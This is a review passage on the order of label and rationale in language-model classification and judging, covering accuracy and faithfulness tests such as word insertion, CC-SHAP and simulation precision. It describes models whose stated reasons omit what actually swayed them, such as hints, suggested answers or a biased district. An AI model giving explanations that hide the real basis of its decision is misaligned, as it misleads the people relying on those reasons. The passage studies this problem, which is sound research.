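### How a rationale can get the decision right, or correct it

In ordinary use, the model chooses the label itself, and whatever facts favoured that label are still in its context when it writes the rationale. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares rationales that a model wrote with and without being given the correct label, in cases where it chose that label on its own. The two versions were about 92% similar in meaning. Two texts about the same image would probably score fairly high anyway, but the result fits the idea that seeing a label changes the rationale little when the model would have chosen that label itself.

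The reasons can also matter to the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had open models pick one of several candidates and then state what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the complaint was true, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. With three small models and four candidates, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect did not reach significance with three other models or with six candidates, so it is modest evidence that a reason given after the choice can name something that influenced it. (How often decide-first rationales are faithful is a question for a later section.)

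A rationale for a wrong label may also contain signs of the error. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that explanations of wrong labels mentioned more words pointing to a different label than explanations of right ones did. The models' explanations were apparently not limited to evidence for the label given.

Ideally, the model notices the error itself. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they collected wrong answers that it contradicted when asked about the facts separately, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City. They then let the model continue writing after the answer, and it retracted the answer in 1.5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

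Yang and Jia used a probe to read from the model's activations whether it treated its answer as true at that moment. The probe predicted retractions much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When they steered the activations towards "false", the models retracted over 70% of their answers, including correct ones. These models seem to have mostly failed to retract because they hadn't detected the error, not because they detected it and hid it.

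Making a model write more after its answer can help it retract a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B often stopped right after its answer. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers about people's birthplaces and professions, up from 26%. The same change made almost no difference on questions that named a parent and asked for their celebrity child. Asking for reasons also makes the model continue, so it may sometimes have the same benefit.

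The prompt has to leave room for a retraction. *EVADE* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for reasons why a given label fits a sentence pair, but lets the model give none if it thinks the label is false. A decide-first prompt could go further and ask for a final label after the rationale, with permission to change the first one. The model then writes in this sequence, with *y₁* for the first label and *y₂* for the final one:

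p(y₁ | x) · p(e | x, y₁) · p(y₂ | x, y₁, e)

The rationale can now influence the recorded label, as in explain-first, but the first label is still in the context and may bias the rationale towards it. In the loan example, the retracting explanation would lead to a recorded "refuse". The fabricated and selective explanations would probably still lead to "approve".

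## Which order gives more accurate labels?

Explain-first gives more accurate labels when the model has to work something out before it can answer, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income. When the evidence is plain from the case, explaining first makes little difference and can reduce accuracy. The early experiments mostly favoured decide-first, partly for reasons that don't apply to today's models.

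Researchers have compared giving reasons before the label with giving them after it, and with giving none. Only the first comparison tests the effect of order, but much of the evidence on newer models comes from the second. Even if giving reasons first is more accurate than giving none, it isn't necessarily more accurate than giving them after the label, because asking the model to justify its label afterwards may itself change the label.

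### Networks trained on explanations

Camburu and colleagues hand-graded the explanations their 2018 networks wrote for the first 100 test pairs of e-SNLI. For the network that chose a label before explaining it, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly.

| Network | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | none written |
| Decide-first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
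| Explain-first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-first with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

(*Attention* lets a network look back at individual words of the two sentences as it writes.)

Writing an explanation before the label lowered label accuracy by more than two percentage points, but writing it afterwards did not. The accuracy figures are averages over five training runs that differed very little, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Far more of the explanations were correct when they came first.

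Neither difference is due to order alone. The explain-first classifier received only the explanation, so it couldn't recover from a bad one. Camburu and colleagues trained the decide-first network on labels and explanations together, gave it a smaller explanation component, and selected the version with the best label accuracy. They trained and selected the explain-first networks only for their explanations. These choices could account for much of the difference in explanation quality.

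Some of the accuracy that explain-first lost may have come from accidental clues in the wording rather than from understanding how the sentences were related. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not know how the two were related, still got 66% of labels right by using such clues. The word "sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. A similar network that had to write explanations from the second sentence alone got only about 7% right. Because these clues can produce a correct label but rarely a correct explanation, a classifier that works only from the explanation has less opportunity to use them.

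*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) argued for decide-first on two grounds. The first is that human explanations are expensive to collect. A decide-first system needs them only for the part that writes explanations, so its label model can learn from every labeled case, while an explain-first system needs an explanation for every training case. The second is that an explain-first system's label model learns from explanations written by people but must later work from worse ones written by another model.

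They tested this with T5-base, a small pre-trained language model, using separate copies for explaining and labelling. Unlike Camburu and colleagues, they let the explain-first label model read the case as well as the explanation. It still lost. The table gives its accuracy on e-SNLI and on CosE, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers:

| System | e-SNLI, 10% of explanations | e-SNLI, all explanations | CosE, all explanations |
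|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-first | 83.87% | 89.22% | 46.93% |
| Explain-first, label model trained on generated explanations | 90.16% | 90.34% | 55.94% |
| Decide-first | 90.81% | 90.81% | 57.74% |

The middle row shows that the mismatch caused most of the loss. When the label model was trained on the same kind of explanation it received in use, explain-first came within half a point of decide-first on e-SNLI and within two points on CosE. On a version of CosE with three possible answers, explain-first scored 65.13% and decide-first scored 65.05%.

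The decide-first label model in this experiment is an ordinary classifier that gets no explanations, so its accuracy stays at 90.81% however many are available. The result therefore shows that explanations didn't help T5 predict these labels. The argument about mismatch also doesn't apply to a prompted language model, which has no separate label model trained on human explanations.

### The same question with prompts

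From 2022, researchers could change the order without training a model, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt (*few-shot* prompting) with the reasons before or after the answer in each. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes such a test on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, to find out whether reasoning in the prompt helps only by leading the model to draw on relevant knowledge. If so, reasoning placed after the answer should also help, but it gave about the same accuracy as no reasoning. On these problems, then, the model had to write its working before the answer to benefit from it.

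That result is about arithmetic, and reading tasks turned out differently. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, ran both orders on four models of the time, with 250 test cases per task. One task was e-SNLI. Another used invented puzzles such as: Danielle is a student, Matthew is a plumber, Mary hangs out with Danielle; who hangs out with a student? The third asked questions about several passages, some of them included to mislead. The table gives the accuracy of explain-first minus that of decide-first, in percentage points:

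| Model | Invented puzzles | Questions about passages | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | −10.6 | +9.3 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3 | −4.2 | +5.4 | −8.3 |
| InstructGPT | +4.9 | +6.7 | −17.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +5.8 | +5.2 | +6.2 |

Explain-first gave more accurate labels on the passages with every model. On e-SNLI it gave less accurate labels with three of the four, and InstructGPT's accuracy fell to 41.8%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, was more accurate with explain-first on all three tasks. Its e-SNLI result is uncertain, though, because its accuracy in each order varied by several points depending on which examples were in the prompt.

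Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was true to the puzzle and whether the answer followed from it. Their results suggest why the weaker models lost accuracy. When OPT explained first, 77% of its explanations were true to the puzzle, but its answer followed from the explanation only 47% of the time, and just 30% of its answers were right. It could often copy true facts from the puzzle but then failed to draw the conclusion. For text-davinci-002, the corresponding figures were 92%, 85% and 86%. Explaining first adds a step between the case and the label, and a model that is bad at that step may do better without it.

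A false explanation can also be a sign that the label is wrong, even when the explanation comes second. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles decide-first, its answer and explanation were both right or both wrong in about 90% of cases. A team can therefore improve accuracy by checking decide-first explanations against the case and sending any label with a false explanation to a person.

### ChatGPT on a hundred film reviews

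Huang and colleagues also ran their film-review test explain-first. This was less accurate than decide-first with either form of explanation:

| Explanation requested | Explain-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Importance score for every word | 85% | 88% |
| Short list of key words | 80% | 83% |

With no explanation at all, accuracy was 92%.

The three-point gap between the orders is well within chance. Both prompts labelled the same sentences, so only the sentences that one prompt got right and the other got wrong can separate them. Suppose decide-first alone was right on *b* sentences and explain-first alone on *c*. The scores of 88 and 85 tell us that *b* − *c* = 3, but not how large *b* and *c* are. If the orders were equally good, each of these sentences would be as likely to favour one order as the other, like a coin toss. The result least compatible with chance is *b* = 3 and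 *c* = 0, and its exact two-sided *p*-value is

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

A split at least as lopsided as 3 against 0 would arise by luck a quarter of the time. Any other split with the same gap has a higher probability, such as 0.375 for 4 against 1 and about 0.63 for 10 against 7. The usual threshold is 0.05, so these figures are not enough to conclude that decide-first is better. The key-word prompts have the same gap, so their minimum is also 0.25, and they are not independent confirmation because they used the same 100 sentences.

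The drop from 92% with no explanation to 85% with explain-first might be real. If the two prompts differed in correctness on only seven sentences, all favoring no explanation, *p* is 0.016, and it stays below 0.05 if they differed on up to nine. But this compares giving reasons with giving none, and the reasons were numerical scores rather than prose. ChatGPT had to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1, and Huang and colleagues suspect that such scores can't capture what makes a sentence positive or negative.

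One of their explain-first examples supports this. The review remarks that it is never a good sign when a film's star spends all of it in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" a score of 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. All the scores in the sentence add up to 2.3, which is strongly positive. Despite this poor explanation, ChatGPT then correctly labelled the review negative. In other cases, the scores may have led it to the wrong label.

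Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with those from two standard methods that remove words from a sentence and record how the model's output changes. None of the three was clearly best within either order. The study has some relevance to faithfulness, but it doesn't show which order is more faithful.

### Why reasons help with some labels and not others

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Some labels depend on a chain of intermediate results, each of which needs the one before it. For example, evaluating "not ((true and false) or true)" means working out the inner bracket, then the outer one, and then negating the result. A model that gives the label first has to do all of this before its first token. If it writes out the steps first, it can read each result from its context when it computes the next.

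A model needs no chain of reasoning to classify a film review that calls the acting superb. The evidence is already in the context, and a rationale mostly repeats it. Writing the rationale first therefore helps little, and it could make the label less accurate if it misstates the review. Ye and Durrett similarly note that the tasks that had gained most from written reasoning in earlier work resembled running a program, whereas their own tasks required reading a text.

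Experiments with and without reasons largely fit this account. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised accuracy on seven of their eight tasks, most of all on algebra problems. More recently, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Their four models, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, date from 2024 and have no training in long reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy of the four:

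| Task | Answer only | Reasons first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 76.0% | 75.6% | −0.4 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 59.3% | 59.1% | −0.2 |
| Judgments about causes in a short story | 58.7% | 64.8% | +6.1 |
| Picking the sarcastic one of two sentences | 56.6% | 75.2% | +18.6 |
| True-or-false logical expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% | +29.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.6% | 80.9% | +56.3 |

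Reasons helped most on arithmetic, where they more than tripled accuracy, and made no measurable difference on two other tasks. On the logical expressions, which have only two possible labels, the models did little better than chance until they wrote out the steps.

The gain on sarcasm is surprising, because sarcasm seems to be a matter of tone. The format of the task may explain it. The model receives two nearly identical sentences, such as one thanking a railway for a train only two minutes late and one thanking it for a train only two hours late. It has to work out what each would mean if sincere and compare them. That is closer to a reasoning problem than to labelling a single message as sarcastic or not. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that tasks about tone need no reasoning.

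On e-SNLI, reasons did not improve accuracy, but six labelled examples without explanations raised it from 59.3% to 72.4%. Possibly the models could interpret the sentences well enough but lacked e-SNLI's rule for separating "neutral" from "contradiction". A model can learn such a convention from examples, but it can't deduce it by reasoning about one case. Adding explanations to the examples hardly changed accuracy, which was 72.6% with human explanations and 70.1% with ones from GPT-4o-mini. A team whose labels depend on its own conventions may therefore gain more from stating them, or from adding examples, than from changing the order of label and reasons.

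The few-shot figures warrant some caution, because six examples without explanations also raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.6% to 72.4%. Final answers alone seem unlikely to teach a model that much arithmetic, so the models may have written out their working in this condition anyway.

The content of the explanations in the examples also affects accuracy. When Dhaini and colleagues replaced them with explanations from a different task, accuracy was lower on all six tasks, by an average of 7.5 points, than with examples chosen for the measured faithfulness of their explanations. So the gains don't come only from including some explanatory text.

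### Models that judge other models' answers

A judge model is a classifier that reads two answers to the same question and labels the first as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and train new ones, and commonly ask for an explanation before the verdict.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested what happens without that explanation. They had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, and showed each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. A consistent judge should choose the same answer both times. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much more alike.

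When Feng and colleagues told the judges to give only a verdict, many became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, inconsistency rose by 52% for Qwen3-30B, while DeepSeek-V3's consistency held steady or improved. Feng and colleagues conclude that the explanation is a useful check in clear-cut comparisons, but that in close ones it is necessary for the weaker models and may not be for the strongest.

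Their own figures make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. With explanations, DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent on 46.7% of the hard pairs and Qwen3-30B on 41.3%, so DeepSeek-V3 wasn't the more reliable judge on this measure. Perhaps DeepSeek-V3 did no worse without the explanation because the explanation had helped it little on the hard pairs.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If it declared every pair a tie, it would be perfectly consistent but useless. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models tended to make more errors against reference labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this is a comparison between models, so it doesn't follow that a prompt change which makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. The experiment also had no condition with the explanation after the verdict, so it is evidence about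 having reasons, not about their order.

Another of their changes may suit classifiers better than either order. They had the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They suggest that the standards otherwise change from one pair to the next. Writing a new rationale for each case can't prevent this, because each rationale may rest on a different standard. The lender could similarly decide in advance how to count a shared mortgage or an irregular income, and include the rule with every application.

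### When the model only expects to explain

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) compared the accuracy of 13 models, including Qwen3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, under two prompts. One asked the question directly, and the other told the model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. The models either had no training in long reasoning or ran with it mostly turned off.

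The instruction raised accuracy in 99 of 117 combinations of model and test. The mean relative improvement was 15.57%, but many of the starting scores were tiny, so small absolute gains became large relative ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doubled its score on one set of competition maths problems, from 1.44% to 2.88%. On the broader tests, most gains were between a tenth of a point and about three points. Some were larger, such as Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

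ChatGPT's accuracy on the film reviews fell by four points when the prompt also requested word scores after the label, but the drop could easily be due to chance (its *p*-value is at least 0.125) or to the odd format. Sin and colleagues' result is broader, but their instruction also specified how and when to state the answer, so the gain may not come entirely from the requirement to justify it afterwards.

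On GSM8K, asking models to justify their answers afterwards improves accuracy much less than having them reason first. Sin and colleagues' ten open models gained about 0.1 percentage points on average from the instruction to justify afterwards, with Llama 3.3 70B rising from 34.27% to 35.78%. Dhaini and colleagues' four models, which included the same Llama, averaged 80.9% when they reasoned first. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, but those differences would not explain such a large gap. The result also agrees with the 2022 finding that reasoning after the answer barely changed accuracy on these problems.

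There is less recent evidence on how order affects accuracy in ordinary classification, where reasons improve accuracy little even when they come first. Siegel and colleagues measured accuracy in both orders on 75 models, and the next section reports their result with their findings on faithfulness. These comparisons don't apply directly to reasoning-trained models, which may work out the label in their reasoning trace whichever order the prompt asks for.

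### Training small models with reasons after the label

Teams that classify large volumes of text often train their own small model, and if they include rationales in the training data, they have to choose where to put them. Sin and colleagues note that Wadhwa and colleagues (2024), among others, have trained small models on a larger model's rationales placed after the label. The small model then learns from the rationales but doesn't have to write them before giving a label.

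Sin and colleagues tried a more radical version on ten open models. They showed each model a question, the answer and a justification that the model itself had written, and trained it only to predict the justification. With *x* for the question, *y* for the answer and *c₁*, …, *c_T* for the tokens of the justification, training minimised

−Σ log p(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The model is given the answer *y*, so training rewarded it only for explaining the right answer, not for producing it. Accuracy still rose in 91% of the combinations of model and test, and in 73% of them it was higher than with the prompt alone. The relative gains were again largest on competition maths, at over 40%, compared with 2% to 5% on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

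Training a model to give its reasons after the label doesn't always help. Sin and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of image tasks in which models trained to answer and then explain did worse than models trained without reasoning.

Training a small model to write its rationale after the label, where it helps, adds no computation when classifying, because software can stop the model as soon as it has written the label. If someone later asks why an application was refused, the team can run the case again and let the model continue to the rationale. A small model trained to explain first has to write a rationale for every case, including the many that nobody will query.

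## Which order gives more faithful reasons?

Neither order reliably gives more faithful reasons. In the largest comparison, which covered 75 models, giving the reasons before the label typically did not make them more faithful. A smaller comparison from 2023 also found no substantial difference. Neither comparison included reasoning-trained models.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who ran the smaller comparison in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, had expected explain-first rationales to reveal more about the decision because the model writes them before the label.

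### Why reasons that come first may not be the real ones

Writing the reasons first makes it possible for the label to depend on them, but doesn't guarantee that it will. On the Anachronisms task, for example, models usually gave the same label when researchers removed the rationale. The argument for explain-first assumes that the model took the label from the reasons when it concludes that they must be the model's real reasons.

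Even if the label does depend on the rationale, the rationale can leave out the factor that shaped it. For example, a loan classifier might be biased against one district. An applicant from that district has a salary and some freelance work, and the model writes that her income is irregular and then writes "refuse". Deleting the remark about her income changes the label to "approve", so the label depends on the rationale. But if she had lived elsewhere, the model would have described the same income as diversified and approved her, so the district decided the case even though the rationale doesn't mention it.

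The district could also affect the label directly, unless a second call assigns the label from the rationale alone. Even then, the district could influence the rationale. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) makes the related point that faithfulness is more likely when a Python program computes the answer from the model's output, but that this design doesn't measure faithfulness.

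Two outputs that Siegel and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct show that the order of label and reasons does little to guarantee faithful reasons. The task, ComVE, is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

In the explain-first example, the sentences were "A mouse is an input device" and "waiting in line is for patient people". The model picked the one about waiting, giving the reason that it was less universally true. When the researchers inserted "unfalteringly" before "waiting", the model picked the mouse sentence with 99.8% probability. Its new rationale was that the sentence is ambiguous because a mouse can also be a rodent. The label follows from this rationale, but "mouse" was just as ambiguous before the insertion.

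In the decide-first example, the model had to choose between "Japan is the main currency used in Yen" and "Yen is the main currency used in Japan". It correctly picked the first, which calls Japan a currency. With "silently" inserted before "used" in the second sentence, it picked that one instead and explained that people don't use currency silently. Although the model wrote this rationale after the label, the rationale includes the word that changed the label.

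### How to score a rationale by inserting words

Siegel and colleagues ran thousands of such insertions in both orders. Of their 75 models, 68 were open models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. Half of these were only *pre-trained*, meaning they had learned to continue text, and the other half were *instruction-tuned* versions, trained to follow requests. The remaining seven were commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

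They used three datasets: e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options. For each dataset they made 20,000 insertions, putting a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Most random insertions sound absurd, so they had a model rate how natural the results were and kept only the top 5%. They used greedy decoding and the same ten worked examples before and after each insertion, so only the inserted word differed.

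They then recorded three things about each insertion:

- *M* is 1 if the new rationale mentions the inserted word, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *D* is 1 if the label changed, and 0 if it stayed the same.
- *C* is how far the label probabilities moved, from 0 to 1.

They calculate *C* as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

C = ½ Σ |p_after(y) − p_before(y)|

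In one decide-first ComVE case, the sentences were "He put a pig into the pan" and "He put stake into the pan". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked the pig sentence with a probability of 97.9%. When "undamaged" was added before "pan" in that sentence, the probability fell to 8.6% and the model picked the other sentence. Its rationale discussed whether "stake" was a misspelling of "steak" and didn't mention the undamaged pan, so *M* is 0, *D* is 1 and *C* is 0.89.

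The *Counterfactual Test* (CT), which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at insertions that changed the label and counts how often the rationale mentions the word. A model that copied out the whole case would get a perfect score. The other measures in the table avoid this problem by also checking how often the rationale mentions words that made no difference:

| Measure | What it calculates | Best long-run score if mentions are unrelated to impact |
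|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test (CT) | Share of label-changing words that the rationale mentions | 1 (perfect) |
| Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) | Correlation between *M* and *C* | 0 |
| phi-CCT | Correlation between *M* and *D* | 0 |
| F-AUROC | How well mentions separate words that changed the label from words that didn't, across rationales of different lengths | 0.5 |

A perfect score is 1 on all four measures.

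The CCT has the advantage of using probabilities. If an insertion moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, the label may change even though the probability barely did. A move from 1% to 49% is a large effect but doesn't change the label. However, developers of commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues proposed the phi-CCT, which needs only the model's text. Across their experimental settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the CT explained only 6%. The CT may therefore rank models very differently from the CCT.

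### Longer rationales can change the score

A model that writes longer reasons will mention more of the inserted words, whether or not they affected its label. This complicates comparing the two orders, because a prompt that changes the order may also change the length of the reasons.

Suppose that for every insertion that changes the label, ten others don't. Write *k* for this ratio, here 0.1. Write *T* for the share of label-changing words that the rationales mention, and *F* for the share of the other words that they mention. Siegel and colleagues show that the phi-CCT is then

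φ = √k · (T − F) / √[(kT + F) · (k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

Take a prompt that produces long rationales, with *T* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.3, and another that produces short ones, with *T* = 0.3 and *F* = 0.05. The formula gives

Long: 0.316 × 0.30 / √(0.36 × 0.74) ≈ 0.18

Short: 0.316 × 0.25 / √(0.08 × 1.02) ≈ 0.28

The counts show why the short rationales get the higher score. Out of 1,100 insertions, 100 change the label:

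| | Label-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Share of mentioned words that changed the label | CT | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long rationales | 60 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Short rationales | 30 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The long rationales mention twice as many of the words that affected the model, but they also mention hundreds that didn't. The long rationales therefore score better on the CT, and the short ones on the phi-CCT. If explain-first merely made a model write less, its phi-CCT could rise and its CT could fall even though the model was no better at identifying the words that affected it.

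F-AUROC is meant to reduce this problem. Siegel and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models five prompts, which asked for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted each prompt as a point, with *F* on the horizontal axis and *T* on the vertical axis. F-AUROC is the area under the line that joins the outermost points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the long and short rationales in the example came from one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.68. Models score higher for separating the words that mattered from the rest, rather than for writing explanations of a particular length.

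Length affected their real results too. Pre-trained models imitated the length of the human explanations in their prompts, so their rationales were shorter than instruction-tuned models' on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA. Pre-trained models scored higher on the phi-CCT for e-SNLI and instruction-tuned models did for ECQA, so the shorter rationales had the higher score on both datasets, as in the example.

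The phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change the label. If two insertions changed it for every ten that didn't, the long rationales would score 0.23 instead of 0.18 with the same *T* and *F*. The order might also affect this ratio, because an inserted word can change an explain-first rationale and lead the model to choose a different label, as "unfalteringly" may have done. A fair comparison of the orders should therefore report *T*, *F* and *k* separately.

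### What 75 models showed

Averaged over datasets and prompts, explaining first typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two findings are connected. On these tasks, the models may not need to reason before choosing the right label, so the rationale may have little to do with the decision even when it comes first.

This fits the evidence on early decisions. It also implies that explain-first might do better on harder tasks, such as adding up an applicant's debts, where the label depends on the written working. The three common-sense datasets can't test that. Even then, a model that needs its written sums to reach "refuse" could fail to mention that the applicant's district affected which debts it counted.

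Another possible reason for the null result is that the tasks have one natural solution. A competent model will probably use that solution, and people will find it the most plausible explanation. The model can then give a faithful rationale in either order by writing what a person would write, without any access to its own decision. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility because pre-trained models, which imitated human explanations, were often about as faithful as instruction-tuned ones. They propose testing it with tasks that have several plausible solutions, and with tasks that give the model an incentive to hide how it decided.

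Model size had a clearer effect than order. Within each family, larger instruction-tuned models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models mentioned more of the words that changed the label and fewer of those that didn't, so their advantage didn't come from writing more. On this evidence, using a larger model would improve faithfulness more than changing the order. However, larger models may just be better at finding the natural solution and its explanation.

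The test has several blind spots:

- It inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so it can't detect reliance on a name, a number or a whole sentence.
- It misses reasons that back each other up. If a film review already calls the acting "superb", adding "brilliant" will hardly move the label, even if the model would rely on either word alone.
- It looks for the inserted word or a word with the same stem. It misses synonyms, and it counts a mention even if the rationale dismisses the word as irrelevant.

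The mouse example shows that a rationale can mention a word without explaining its effect on the choice. The rationale quotes the sentence about waiting, including "unfalteringly", so the test would count the rationale as faithful. But it describes that sentence as logical and attributes the choice to the ambiguity of "mouse", so a reader would not learn from it that "unfalteringly" had made the difference.

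### Tests built for one order

Researchers designed most faithfulness tests for only one of the two orders, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Parcalabescu and Frank list six methods:

| Method | Sign of an unfaithful rationale | Designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word into the case | The label changes and the rationale doesn't mention the word | Decide-first |
| Build a new case from the rationale | The model gives the new case a different label | Decide-first |
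| Add noise, or compare the most important words | The label and the rationale react to noise differently or rely on different words | Decide-first |
| Suggest an answer | The suggestion changes the label and the rationale doesn't mention it | Explain-first |
| Plant a mistake in the rationale | The label ignores the mistake | Explain-first |
| Compare each word's contribution to the label and to the rationale (CC-SHAP) | The contributions differ | Both |

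Planting a mistake in the reasons tests whether the label depends on them, while inserting a word into the case tests whether the reasons reflect what influenced the label. Suppose one paper reports that 70% of explain-first labels responded to planted mistakes, and another that 50% of decide-first rationales mentioned the inserted word. The 20-point difference would not show that explain-first is more faithful, because the figures measure different things, even if both papers call them "faithfulness". Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by using the insertion test in both orders.

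Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure *self-consistency*, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness to the process inside the model. A model's label and rationale could match even if different mechanisms produced them. When Parcalabescu and Frank applied the existing tests to the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed greatly between tests. The tests are still useful, because a rationale that doesn't mention a word that changed the label is incomplete whatever happened inside the model. But a high score is weaker evidence that the rationale describes the actual decision.

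Their own method, CC-SHAP, compares which words of the case matter to the label with which words matter to the rationale. It uses *Shapley values*, a way of dividing a result among everything that contributed to it. Take a review that says only "superb acting", with invented probabilities for the label "positive":

| Words the model can see | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| "acting" | 0.50 |
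| "superb" | 0.90 |
| "superb acting" | 0.94 |

Adding "superb" raises the probability by 0.40 when "acting" is hidden and by 0.44 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.42. Adding "acting" raises the probability by 0 when "superb" is hidden and by 0.04 when it is visible, so its value is 0.02. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.44. A longer text has too many combinations of words to try them all, so Parcalabescu and Frank use a random sample of them.

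They do the same for each token of the rationale, then compare the two sets of contributions. If "superb" matters most to the label but "acting" matters most to the rationale, the score is low. The method needs no inserted words and doesn't depend on whether the rationale repeats a word exactly. But, as they acknowledge, it still measures only consistency, because a label and a rationale can depend on the same words for different reasons.

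Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models and could neither find nor rule out an effect of model size, whereas Siegel and colleagues tested 75 and found a clear effect. The studies used different measures, which might explain the different results, but so might the number of models, since a trend is much harder to detect with fewer models.

### Can a reader predict what the model will do next?

Readers can use a rationale to predict how the model will treat other cases. If a lender's model refuses an applicant and its rationale is that her debts are 43% of her income, readers will expect it to refuse someone at 45%. If it approves that person, the rationale has misled readers, even if every statement in it was true.

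Chen and colleagues measured this in both orders with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, was hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't hard to find there.

They used two tasks: yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and choosing the better of two responses to a post. For each explanation, they had language models write six or ten related questions. People then read the explanation and worked out what the model should answer to each question, or said that the explanation didn't settle it. Chen and colleagues call the share of correct predictions *simulation precision*:

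precision = (predictions that match the model's answer) / (questions that the explanation settles)

Precision was about 80%, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Explain-first did not substantially outperform decide-first.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their measure was sensitive enough to detect differences by testing it on explanations they knew were bad. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a large difference in quality, but it could still miss a small difference between the orders. Participants also often disagreed about what an explanation implied, especially on the task of choosing a response, which makes small differences harder to detect.

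In the same check, when a model answered first and then explained its answer, the explanation helped readers predict its other answers fairly well, so decide-first explanations are not arbitrary. But this doesn't prove that the model has access to its decision. If it answers most questions correctly, any true explanation will help readers predict its answers, whoever wrote it.

Measuring what an explanation adds requires knowing how well people predict a model's answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase design in which people and judge models predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations. Running that design with both output orders, reasons first and label first, would give a more useful comparison than precision alone.

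Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between precision and plausibility. A team that picks the order whose rationales its staff prefer may therefore get rationales that are more convincing but no better at predicting what the model will do.

### When irrelevant information sways the model

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that when a model explains before answering, a hint can change its answer without appearing in the explanation. They added hints to the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the answer was always A, or edited the case to invite a stereotype.

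Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the problem with a model that has to say whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) is 3 or 6. Without a hint, it multiplies the numbers and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. The answer follows from the written step, but the model wrote that step because of the user's suggestion, which the rationale leaves out.

They object that a model may not recognise such a cue as an influence, and so can't be expected to report it. This is a good reason not to call the model deceptive, but its explanation still omits the factor that decided the answer, so it is unfaithful by the definition used here.

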